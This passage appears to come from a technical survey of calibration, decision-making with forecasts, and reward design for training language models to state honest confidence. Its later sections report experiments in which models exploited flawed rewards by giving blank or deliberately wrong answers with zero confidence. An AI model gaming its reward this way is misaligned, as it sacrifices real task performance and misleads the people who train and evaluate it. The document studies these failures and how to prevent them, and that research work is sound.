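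Until recently, the methods that needed the least data chose their probabilities partly at random. The same question could get 60% one day and 70% the next, which made the system hard to audit. The best known method without randomness needed about 1/ε⁶ examples. Noarov and Roth (2026) showed in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that 1/ε³ examples are enough for a deterministic method.

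Simply fixing the random choices in advance may not preserve calibration. Suppose there are two equally common claims, one always false and one always true. For the false claim, an answerer states a probability of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 the rest of the time. For the true claim, it states 2/3 two-thirds of the time and 1/3 the rest of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, because the claim is true a third of the time when it states 1/3 and two-thirds of the time when it states 2/3. If it instead has to choose one of these numbers for each claim and keep to it, it is no longer calibrated. Giving both claims the same number results in an ECE of 1/6, since half of the claims are true. Giving them different numbers results in an ECE of at least 1/3.

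The difficulty comes from questions that appear often. Noarov and Roth use the training data to estimate how often each repeated question has a true outcome, then restrict the random choice to a range of probabilities near that estimate. The range is narrower for questions that appear more often. They then fix the random choices permanently. This changes little for common questions, because their ranges are already narrow, and the errors on rare questions are individually small and largely cancel. The same approach works for outcome indistinguishability when the tests take the question, the stated probability and one outcome as input.

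## When can a user safely act on the stated probabilities?

Suppose a person loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day, 0.9 by being caught in the rain without one, and nothing otherwise. Gopalan and Hu use this example to ask how someone should act on a forecast that may be wrong. If the true chance of rain is p, carrying the umbrella costs 0.1(1 − p) on average and leaving it at home costs 0.9p. Carrying is at least as good when

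0.1(1 − p) ≤ 0.9p, which means p ≥ 0.1.

If a forecast is calibrated, the user can treat it as the true chance, even though it isn't. It rains on 5% of the days with a forecast of 5%, so on those days leaving the umbrella at home gives an average loss of 0.045 and carrying it gives 0.095. The same comparison works for every other forecast, so no rule for acting on the forecast does better than carrying the umbrella when the forecast is 10% or more. Gopalan and Hu prove that trusting a calibrated forecast is the best policy for any decision, with any number of actions. They also prove the converse, that if trusting the forecast is the best policy for every possible decision, the forecast is calibrated.

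*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the two benefits of calibration "no surprises" and "no regrets". "No surprises" means that the user's average loss is what the forecasts implied it would be, and "no regrets" means that no other use of the same forecasts would have lowered it. Even a forecaster who always states the base rate provides both benefits, so the loss may still be large.

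### What miscalibration costs

Suppose it rains on 20% of the days with a 5% forecast. On those days the user leaves the umbrella at home, expecting to lose 0.045 a day, but loses 0.18. Carrying it would have reduced the loss to 0.08, so trusting the forecast adds 0.10 a day. If it rains on 80% of the days with a 50% forecast, the error is twice as large but adds nothing to the loss, because the user should carry the umbrella either way.

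More generally, suppose a user with threshold t loses t by acting on a false claim and 1 − t by failing to act on a true one. The umbrella user has t = 0.1. Suppose also that a fraction f of the claims with some stated probability are true. If f and the stated probability fall on opposite sides of t, a user who trusts the stated probability loses an extra |f − t| per decision on average. Otherwise, the user loses nothing extra.

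### Proper scores as averages over thresholds

Imagine one user for every threshold between 0 and 1, all acting on a stated probability of q. If the claim is true, the users with thresholds above q fail to act, and their losses add up to

∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − q)²/2.

If the claim is false, the users with thresholds below q act wrongly, and their losses add up to

∫ from 0 to q of t dt = q²/2.

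These integrals are half the Brier loss, so the Brier loss is twice the average loss of users whose thresholds are spread evenly. Giving threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) turns the two integrals into −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which is the log loss. For other proper scores, the curvature of G gives the weights, as in Schervish's result. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) builds on a version of this result that goes back to Savage.

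If a user always picks the best action for the stated probability, the user's loss is a proper score, because no report leads to a better action than the true probability does. An answerer that does well under every proper score therefore serves every such user well.

Doing well under one score is not enough, because a good average over thresholds can hide a bad result at one of them. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 100% chance of rain on half of all days. On the other half, the forecaster gives a 5% chance, but it rains on 20% of those days.

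| Forecasts | Brier loss | Umbrella user's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's | 0.091 | 0.090 |
| The base rate of 60% every day | 0.240 | 0.040 |

The forecaster has a much lower Brier loss, but the umbrella user would lose less than half as much by carrying an umbrella every day as by following the forecasts.

### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu proposed calibration decision loss in 2024 to measure how much users can lose by taking forecasts at face value. It is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain by relabelling the forecasts before acting on them. It is zero only for calibrated forecasts, and Gopalan and Hu show that it lies between the square of the expected calibration error (ECE) and twice the ECE.

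Two forecasters with an ECE of 0.05 show how wide that range is. One always states 50%, but it rains on 55% of days. A user who earns 1 for each correct guess, and guesses "dry" when the forecast is 50%, is right on 45% of days instead of 55%, so the calibration decision loss is 0.10. The other forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is 5 points too high. A user with a single threshold then chooses the wrong action only when the forecast is just above it, where the two actions have nearly the same expected payoff. The calibration decision loss is below 0.003, since users with more complicated choices can't lose more than the worst-off user with a single threshold.

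Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues show that no finite sample is enough to estimate this quantity in general, because the definition allows any relabelling. They therefore looked for restrictions on the relabelling that make estimation manageable. Allowing only relabellings that change gradually with the forecast, the kind used in smooth calibration error, does not help. Such a relabelling can still cross a user's threshold any number of times, and every crossing changes the user's action, so it can pick out arbitrarily complicated sets of forecasts. Allowing only relabellings that never reverse the order of two forecasts does help, because they cross each threshold at most once. Estimation is also manageable for relabellings that cross each threshold a modest number of times.

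An old method called Pool Adjacent Violators finds the best order-preserving relabelling. It replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency, then merges neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose forecasts of 20%, 40% and 60% are equally common, and it rains on 10%, 50% and 30% of those days. The last two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, giving new forecasts of 10%, 40% and 40%. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the result is essentially as good as any other order-preserving relabelling under every bounded proper score, and so for every user.

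### U-calibration

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proposes a weaker requirement than calibration. It compares a user who trusts the forecasts with one who is given the base rate every day. The regret is the first user's total loss minus the second's, and the U-calibration error is the largest regret among all users with bounded losses. If this error grows more slowly than the number of days, no such user does noticeably worse in the long run by trusting the forecasts than by relying on the base rate.

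Calibrated forecasts meet this standard, but so do some badly calibrated ones. The answerer that gives 75% to claims that are always true and 25% to claims that are always false has an ECE of 0.25. Users with thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75 make no mistakes, and all other users act as they would on the base rate of 50%. No user has any regret, although one with a threshold of 0.2 would gain from treating 25% as 0%.

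The weaker standard is easier to reach when the outcomes can follow any sequence. Over T days, total calibration error must grow at least about as fast as T^0.54 in the worst case, and with the best known methods it can grow almost as fast as T^(2/3). Kleinberg and colleagues' method keeps the U-calibration error to about √T. Ignoring constants, over 10,000 days √T is 100, while T^(2/3) is about 460. Hu and Wu's method achieves nearly the same √T rate for calibration decision loss.

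However, regret of order √T is higher than necessary for some users. Under squared error, a forecaster who states the average of past outcomes has regret of only about log T. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the earlier methods don't match this even when it never rains. On each of the first √T days, one of them has at least a 12% chance of stating that rain is certain. Over 10,000 days, that adds up to a total Brier loss of about 12 or more.

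Nature can alternate wet and dry days so that the past average keeps crossing 0.5, which makes a user with that threshold wrong every day. Frongillo and colleagues fix this by adding random noise to the average, with a typical size of about 1/√t on day t. The noise makes any threshold hard to exploit, but shrinks fast enough that its total variance, roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, grows only as log T. The same forecasts therefore have a regret of about √T for every user with bounded losses and about log T under squared error. A more elaborate version does nearly as well with more than two outcomes.

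### Decision calibration

Calibration is harder to check when a question has many possible answers. A program that examines photographs of skin lesions might give probabilities for seven conditions. Full calibration requires that, among patients who receive the same seven probabilities, each condition occurs as often as stated. Even if every probability is rounded to a multiple of 10%, there are 8,008 possible lists of probabilities, and checking each one requires enough patients who received it. The number of lists can grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

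Calibrating only the probability of the most likely answer is much easier than calibrating the probabilities of all the answers, but it helps few users. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows that it is exactly what a user needs to choose between accepting the top answer and saying "I don't know", if all wrong answers are equally harmful. An AI's stated confidence in its answer, if calibrated, serves the same purpose. But a doctor who hears that a lesion is 70% likely to be harmless also needs to know whether the other 30% is melanoma.

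Zhao and colleagues proposed an intermediate condition called decision calibration. It is defined for a chosen class of loss functions and the decision rules that are best for each of them. For every combination of loss function and rule, the average loss computed from the forecasts must equal the average loss the user actually incurs. A user whose loss function is in the class therefore knows their average loss in advance, and can't reduce it by switching to a rule that is best for another loss function in the class.

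Checking whether the probabilities are safe to act on is feasible when a user has only a few actions, because such a user ignores most of the detail in a forecast. A hospital deciding whether to treat a patient divides all possible lists of probabilities into two regions, one where it treats and one where it doesn't. Forecasts only have to be right on average within each region, not for each list separately. The expected loss of each action is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so the boundary between regions is always flat. Flat boundaries are simple enough to check with a moderate amount of data, which grows polynomially with the numbers of actions and possible answers.

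The correction method repeatedly searches for the division into regions where the forecasts are furthest off, then shifts the forecasts in each region by their average error. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a skin-lesion classifier that was right about 90% of the time. Before correction, the actual loss for a hospital choosing whether to treat was generally much greater than the forecasts implied; afterwards, the two almost matched. Across 500 random loss functions with three actions each, about five rounds of correction reduced both the average and the worst gap between expected and actual loss. Accuracy also rose by 0.4 percentage points. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, an image benchmark with 1,000 categories, where the method was more prone to overfitting.

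### Omniprediction

So far, the user has only compared different ways of using the same forecasts. A rule that looks directly at the case might still do better. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, set a standard that rules this out for a chosen class of rival rules. An omnipredictor is a single predictor p such that, for every loss in a family, some simple function k of its output satisfies

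average loss of k(p) ≤ average loss of the best rival + δ.

The prediction p stays the same for every loss, although the best rival can differ. The function k depends on the loss but can be computed without further data. It essentially gives the action a user would choose if p were the true probability.

Training on one user's loss doesn't usually produce predictions that users with other losses can act on. Suppose the chance that a claim is true is x/(x + z), where x and z are two measured features. A user with a threshold of 0.5 should act when x ≥ z, and one with a threshold of 0.1 should act when 9x ≥ z. A classifier trained for the first user learns the boundary x = z, and the second user's boundary can't be recovered from its output, whereas an omnipredictor serves both users.

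Multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a family, is enough to produce an omnipredictor. For example, a rival rule might use the clouds to choose an action on days with a 30% forecast of rain. If the forecaster is multicalibrated for types of cloud, it rains on 30% of those days for every type of cloud. The rival therefore can't do better than the best fixed action for those days, which is the one a user who trusts the forecast takes. The same holds for every other forecast. The formal proof assumes only that the rival's output is uncorrelated with the outcome among cases with the same forecast. It also requires a convex loss, for which replacing varied actions with their average never raises the average loss. Under this weaker assumption, the result can fail for losses that aren't convex.

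A cheaper route uses calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines ordinary calibration with correct averages in each group. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) introduced it, and the argument compares real outcomes with outcomes drawn from the answerer's own probabilities:

1. Calibration ensures that a user who trusts the forecasts has the same average loss on real and simulated outcomes.
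2. A rival's loss depends only on how many claims are true among those it acts on and among the rest. If the forecasts have the right average in both sets, the rival's loss is also the same on real and simulated outcomes.
3. On simulated outcomes the forecasts are the true probabilities, so no rival beats trusting them. By the first two steps, no rival does so on real outcomes either.

The computation needed is comparable to that for multiaccuracy alone.

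However, Casacuberta and colleagues prove that an omnipredictor needn't be calibrated, or even right on average. Suppose half of a set of claims are true and no rival can tell which. Stating 50% for every claim is then as good as any rival. Raising the true claims to 100% while leaving the false ones at 50% can only help users, so the result is still an omnipredictor, but its average stated probability is 75%, though only half the claims are true. Its users do at least as well as any rival, but they may be surprised that the claims it gives 50% are never true. Casacuberta and colleagues show that a stronger standard, under which a user's advantage over each rival must be the same on real and simulated outcomes, does require a form of calibrated multiaccuracy.

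Dropping the calibration requirement also reduces the amount of data needed. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that with n examples, the error in calibrated multiaccuracy can't in general shrink faster than n^(−2/5), while the error in omniprediction for proper scores can shrink at about n^(−1/2). With 100,000 examples, and ignoring constants, these errors are 0.01 and 0.003. Casacuberta and colleagues note that the gap arises from measuring calibration by ECE, and that a weaker form of calibration allows the faster rate. The fastest methods previously produced randomised forecasts, but Gibbs and Tibshirani removed the randomness for proper scores, and Noarov and Roth did so for much broader families of losses.

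### Users who know more than the forecaster

These guarantees assume that the user relies on the forecast alone, but many users have other information they should use. Suppose a calibrated forecast gives an 8% chance of rain, so the umbrella user leaves the umbrella at home and loses 0.072 a day on average. It rains on 26% of the days when the user can see dark clouds, which are a quarter of these days, and on 2% of the rest. Carrying the umbrella only under dark clouds cuts the average loss to 0.032. Multicalibration would have made the forecasts reflect the clouds, but only if the forecaster had data on them. Similarly, it can't account for what a doctor learns by examining a patient if the answerer never receives that information.

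Zhao and colleagues also assume that the loss from a mistake doesn't vary with any detail of the case other than the outcome. If the forecasts are worst on the days when getting wet would ruin an expensive suit, the average loss will be higher than the user expects. They add that a hospital can rely on decision calibration across its patients but can't promise any one patient a low expected loss.

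The guarantees also assume that forecasts, and the actions people base on them, don't affect the outcomes. This is true of rain forecasts, but a forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure. The forecast may then be perfectly calibrated, even though the bank would have survived if the forecaster had stated a lower probability.

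## How can an answer and its confidence be rewarded together?

An answerer chooses its answer, so it influences whether that answer is right and determines which claim its stated confidence is about. The proofs that reporting honest confidence maximizes the expected score assume that this claim is fixed. If training rewards only the accuracy of the stated confidence, the answerer can raise its score by choosing answers that are easy to judge, such as ones that are certainly wrong.

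Let p be the chance that an answer is right and q the stated confidence. With the sign of the Brier loss flipped so that higher is better, a right answer earns −(1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². An honest answerer, who states q = p, earns on average

−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p).

This is −0.21 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and −0.25 for one with a 50% chance. A blank answer is never right, so giving it with 0% confidence earns 0, the highest possible score. Only an answer that is certain to be right earns as much.

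Reinforcement learning can lead a model to this policy. Suppose a model answers a hard question many times with a calibrated confidence of 30%, which earns −0.21 on average. If a few attempts come out blank with 0% confidence, they earn 0, and training makes such attempts more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they took a model that already answered well and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, but so did its Brier loss and expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is a perfect score.

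### Adding a reward for being right

The repair that Damani and colleagues propose is to add 1 point for a right answer. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one still earns −q², so the average is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)².

The term (p − q)² is the expected score lost by misreporting confidence, so honest confidence is best whatever the answer. With honest confidence, the expected score is p², which is higher for answers more likely to be right. If a model has two candidate answers with chances of 0.6 and 0.3 of being right, their expected scores are 0.36 and 0.09, and a blank answer scores 0.

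The repair fails if the penalty is too large for the bonus. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest answerer earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative when p is below 0.5. If the log score replaces the Brier score, an honest answerer earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative when p is below about 0.65. A blank answer with 0% confidence still earns 0 under both rewards, so below these levels it earns more than an honest attempt.

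| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + double Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blank answer) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even the sound version gives little reason to try harder on difficult questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the expected reward under correctness alone, but only 0.01 when the expected reward is p². Halving the weight of the Brier penalty would raise this gain to 0.055, but would also weaken the penalty for misreporting confidence.

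### Which rewards never favour a wrong answer?

Tan, Lin and colleagues answer this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They let a right answer earn f(q) and a wrong one g(q), where f and g can be any smooth functions of the stated confidence. Such a reward never favours a wrong answer exactly when it meets three conditions:

1. p·f′(p) + (1 − p)·g′(p) = 0 for every p between 0 and 1, where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g.
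2. As confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises.
3. At a confidence of (almost) 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one, so f(0) ≥ g(0).

The first two conditions make the reward proper. The third stops the answerer from gaining by being wrong. It comes from the average reward of an honest answerer, p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p). The slope of this average is f(p) − g(p), because the other terms sum to zero by the first condition. An answer that is more likely to be correct therefore has a higher average reward wherever f(p) exceeds g(p). The second condition makes the gap between f and g smallest at zero confidence, so checking the gap there is enough.

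The test is whether a right answer given with zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer given with zero confidence, or f(0) ≥ g(0). Correctness plus a Brier penalty just passes, because both rewards are 0. Doubling the Brier penalty makes it fail, because f(0) drops to −1 while g(0) stays at 0. The log score also fails, because f(0) is minus infinity and no finite bonus for a right answer can offset that.

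Damani and colleagues proved that their repair works with bounded proper scores, but a reward with an unbounded penalty can also work. One example gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Both rewards are 0 when q = 0, and the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches 100%. The log score fails because it also penalises right answers without limit as q approaches 0.

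A developer might prefer a reward that fails the third condition, so that the answerer declines when it is unsure. If the grader counts "I don't know" as wrong, the double Brier penalty makes declining the best policy below 50% confidence. Tan and colleagues describe a general way to set such a threshold by subtracting constants from f and g. However, their method sets the confidence at which an honest answerer's average reward stops falling and starts to rise, and answering beats declining only at some higher confidence. For example, applying their method to correctness plus Brier with a level of 25% makes declining the better choice below 50%. These rewards also treat an honest "I don't know" the same as gibberish, because both count as wrong.

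### The same reward from penalties for errors

Kalai and colleagues' proposal, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, leads to the same family of rewards. Instead of announcing one threshold t, a developer can average over all of them. An answerer that states a confidence of q would answer at every threshold below q and decline at the rest. If threshold t has weight w(t), a right answer earns the sum of the weights below q, and a wrong answer earns the weighted sum of the penalties below q. With w(t) = 2(1 − t), these are

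∫ from 0 to q of 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

for a right answer and

−∫ from 0 to q of 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = −∫ from 0 to q of 2t dt = −q²

for a wrong one, which is exactly the correctness-plus-Brier reward. A stated confidence of 60%, for example, earns 0.84 if the answer is right and −0.36 if it is wrong.

This weight treats users with different thresholds equally. Compared with never acting, a user with threshold t gains 1 − t by acting on a true claim and loses t by acting on a false one. Kalai and colleagues' scheme divides both numbers by 1 − t so that a right answer always earns 1. The weight 2(1 − t) cancels that division and leaves a factor of 2. Correctness plus Brier is therefore twice the average gain of users with evenly spread thresholds.

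Two groups, led by Jiayun Wu and Sean Wu, had already built rewards by averaging over thresholds. Tan and colleagues prove that every smooth reward that never favours a wrong answer is such an average, plus a constant for right answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong ones. Much of the mathematics is older. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible probability measurement procedures*, derived almost the same integrals for proper scores. They also considered a fixed bonus for including the right answer among several options, each with its own probability.

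The weights also determine whether overconfidence or underconfidence is penalized more. Giving every threshold the same weight in Kalai and colleagues' scheme produces the reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% lowers the average reward by 0.13 compared with stating 70%, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under correctness plus Brier, either error lowers it by 0.04. A developer who expects training to leave the model somewhat overconfident could choose the equal-weight reward to counteract this.

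### Training a model on both rewards

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with several paragraphs of text, and answering it requires facts from two of them. They removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with it and then stated its confidence.

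| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with a second model trained to supply the confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and removed most of the calibration error. Stated confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with the score for this rising from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.69. The model trained on correctness alone had stated at least 90% confidence for almost every answer.

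Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the instruction to discuss possible mistakes. Giving that instruction to the model trained on correctness alone reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing it from the model trained on the combined reward raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. The size of the improvement also depended on the model. With the same training data, using the combined reward instead of correctness alone lowered the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

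Calibration transferred unevenly to questions unlike those in training. On TriviaQA, the combined reward gave an ECE of 0.06, against 0.38 for rewarding correctness alone. On SimpleQA, where the model got only 12% of answers right, the ECE was still 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, the combined reward gave a worse ECE than correctness alone, 0.30 against 0.09. Both models got about 91% of those questions right, so constant high confidence happened to match the results, and the model trained with the combined reward was too cautious. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones much better, scoring 0.73 against 0.50.

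Damani and colleagues also asked the model the same question repeatedly and added up its confidence in the different answers it gave. Since only one answer could be right, the total should not exceed 1. The total stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but often went higher on other datasets, though less so than after training on correctness alone.

On mathematics problems, the combined reward lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.7% compared with 72.9%. A second model trained to judge the answers reached the same ECE but separated right answers from wrong ones better, scoring 0.78 against 0.67. Showing the model 500 worked examples of how to analyse uncertainty before reinforcement learning closed this gap, but reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field.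 Adding one sentence to the instructions telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

### Do models learn to answer wrongly on purpose?

In a toy task that Damani and colleagues designed to be uncertain, rewarding correctness plus the log score taught a model to give wrong answers deliberately. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. With the log score, it learned to give an invalid option with 0% confidence nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. With the Brier score instead, it reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. The instructions mentioned the invalid option, which made the exploit easy to find. On HotpotQA, accuracy did not collapse with the log score and reached 59.5%.

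Tan and colleagues found the behaviour on ordinary questions. They trained a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on four datasets, including two mathematics datasets (BigMath and DeepMath) and a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question. The table shows the share of correct answers after training.

| Reward | Altered HotpotQA, easy | Altered HotpotQA, medium | Altered HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
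|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% |
| Correctness + double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the double Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on the easy questions in the altered HotpotQA and more than half on the hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, because the reward favours giving up only when the chance of being right is below 50%. Late in training, models sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A developer who watches only overall accuracy could miss such a change, because gains on easy questions can hide it.

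A reward that favours wrong answers may look harmless on one dataset and ruin training on another. On the hard BigMath problems, the model was right less than a third of the time, yet the double Brier penalty barely changed its accuracy. On DeepMath, the same penalty reduced its accuracy to zero, even on easy problems that it could otherwise solve about half the time. Tan and colleagues leave open when a model will learn to exploit such a reward.

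The log score can be made safe by reducing its weight and keeping stated confidence away from 0 and 1. In one version, Tan and colleagues multiplied the log score by about 0.19 and set a minimum confidence of about 0.5%. A right answer then always earned more than a wrong one at the same confidence, and accuracy on every dataset stayed close to that achieved by rewarding correctness alone.

A reward can also meet all three conditions and still train a model badly, because the theorem only identifies which policy earns the most reward, not whether training will reach it. The lopsided reward, which has an unlimited penalty for confident errors, never favours a wrong answer. But on DeepMath, the model trained with it got only 33.1% of the easy problems right, compared with 53.1% under correctness alone. One possible reason is that it rewards progress on difficult problems even less than correctness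 plus Brier does. When the model has a 30% chance of being right, a small increase in that chance earns 36% as much as under correctness alone, compared with 60% under correctness plus Brier.

### Scoring the confidence after fixing the answer

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to generate the answer first and train only the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) does this with a reward based on the log score, clipped so that the penalty stays finite. During training, the model receives a question together with its own earlier answer and chooses only what confidence to state, so it can't raise its reward by giving a worse answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report substantially better calibration, including on tasks outside the training data. However, this training doesn't improve the answers, so accuracy has to come from elsewhere.

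Damani and colleagues tried a similar separation with the Brier score. They further trained the model already trained on correctness, applying the new reward only to its discussion of uncertainty and its stated confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and the ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but the stated confidence scored only 0.53 at separating right answers from wrong ones, barely better than guessing. The model had learned roughly how often it was right, but not which questions it got right. Damani and colleagues suspect that the earlier training on correctness left the model a poor starting point, and that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other.

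Confidence can also be trained without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every number it could write next. After the model has answered and written "Confidence:", they read off its probability r(i) for each whole percentage i from 0 to 100. The loss is

sum over i of r(i) × (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the average Brier loss over all the confidences the model might have stated. If the answer has a 66.7% chance of being right, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on 67.

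The method needs only 2,000 questions with one answer each, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. On HotpotQA, it cut the ECE from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues also trained a Llama model to judge the answers of GPT-4o, whose weights they couldn't change. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.11 with Llama's confidence and 0.26 with its own.

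Other rewards may make the Brier term unnecessary. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines correctness and Brier rewards with coverage rewards, which depend on how many questions a model can answer within set limits on risk. The Brier term was meant to stabilize early training, when coverage rewards can be noisy, but removing it made little difference and sometimes improved the results.

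## How can several free-text answers with probabilities be scored?

"Paris 60%, Lyon 30%" gives a user more information than "Paris 60%" because it shows what else the answerer considered. On a multiple-choice question, the answerer can spread its probability over the printed options, but with free text it has to name the candidates itself. Two of them may be the same answer in different words, and some of the probability belongs to answers it never names.

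The Brier score can handle unnamed answers. With many possible answers, the Brier loss adds up the squared errors over all of them. If c is the probability on the correct answer, the loss is

(1 − c)² + (sum of q² over the wrong answers) = 1 − 2c + (sum of q² over all answers).

An unnamed answer counts as having probability 0, so it adds nothing to the sum of squares, and nobody needs to know how many such answers exist. Subtracting the loss from 1 gives

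reward = 2 × (probability on the correct answer) − (sum of all squared probabilities).

For Paris at 0.6 and Lyon at 0.3, the squared probabilities add up to 0.45. The reward is 1.2 − 0.45 = 0.75 if Paris is right, 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15 if Lyon is right, and −0.45 if neither is.

If each named answer has a true chance p and a stated probability q, the expected reward is the sum of 2pq − q², or

(sum of p²) − (sum of (p − q)²).

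Each answer's expected reward is therefore highest when the model reports its honest probability p, and that maximum is p². Naming Lyon as well as Paris raises the total expected reward from 0.36 to 0.45, while adding a candidate with a 1% chance of being correct raises it by only 0.0001.

Naming the right answer doesn't guarantee a positive score. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, uses the example of the 2026 Super Bowl, which the Seattle Seahawks won. A forecast of Seahawks 0.55, Chiefs 0.25 and 49ers 0.10 scores 0.725. A forecast of Seahawks 0.15 and Chiefs 0.55 scores below zero, which is worse than giving no answer.

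### The leftover probability

In the first example, 10% of the probability belongs to cities other than Paris and Lyon. In *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, Resin (2023) spreads any such remainder evenly over all the unlisted answers and then applies a proper score. Resin proves that, for a list of fixed length, the best report is the most likely answers with their true probabilities. The proof requires each listed answer to get at least as much probability as each unlisted one.

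If k of m possible answers are listed and the leftover probability r is spread evenly over the rest, each unlisted answer gets r/(m − k). As m grows, this share approaches zero and the Brier version approaches the reward above. The log score has no such limit, because the log loss when the right answer is unlisted is ln((m − k)/r), which keeps growing with m. For a leftover of 10% spread over a million answers, it is about 16.

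A short list can score nearly as well as a full one under the Brier score. Resin gives an example with five options whose chances are 0.50, 0.44, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Listing only the first gives an expected loss of 0.688, listing the first two gives 0.587, and listing all five gives 0.586.

### Training on a single guess

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, asked for only one guess and its probability, q. They set the probability of every other answer to 0, which leaves a single squared term. A right guess scores 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one scores −q². This is the same correctness-plus-Brier reward that Damani and colleagues derived in a different way.

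In a footnote, Chandak and colleagues admit that the assumption is technically incorrect, because the forecaster may consider other answers possible and should ideally report them all. The assumption doesn't distort the stated confidence, since the expected reward is highest at q = p however the remaining probability is divided. But it discards information about the other answers. Two answerers with the same confidence in Paris get the same expected reward, even if one puts nearly all the remaining probability on Lyon and the other spreads it over many cities.

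The training set, OpenForesight, comes from about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model checked the questions and picked the best one from each article. Over 40% of the chosen questions gave away the answer in their text, and training on the uncorrected questions made a model worse at forecasting. After rewriting and filtering, 52,183 questions remained.

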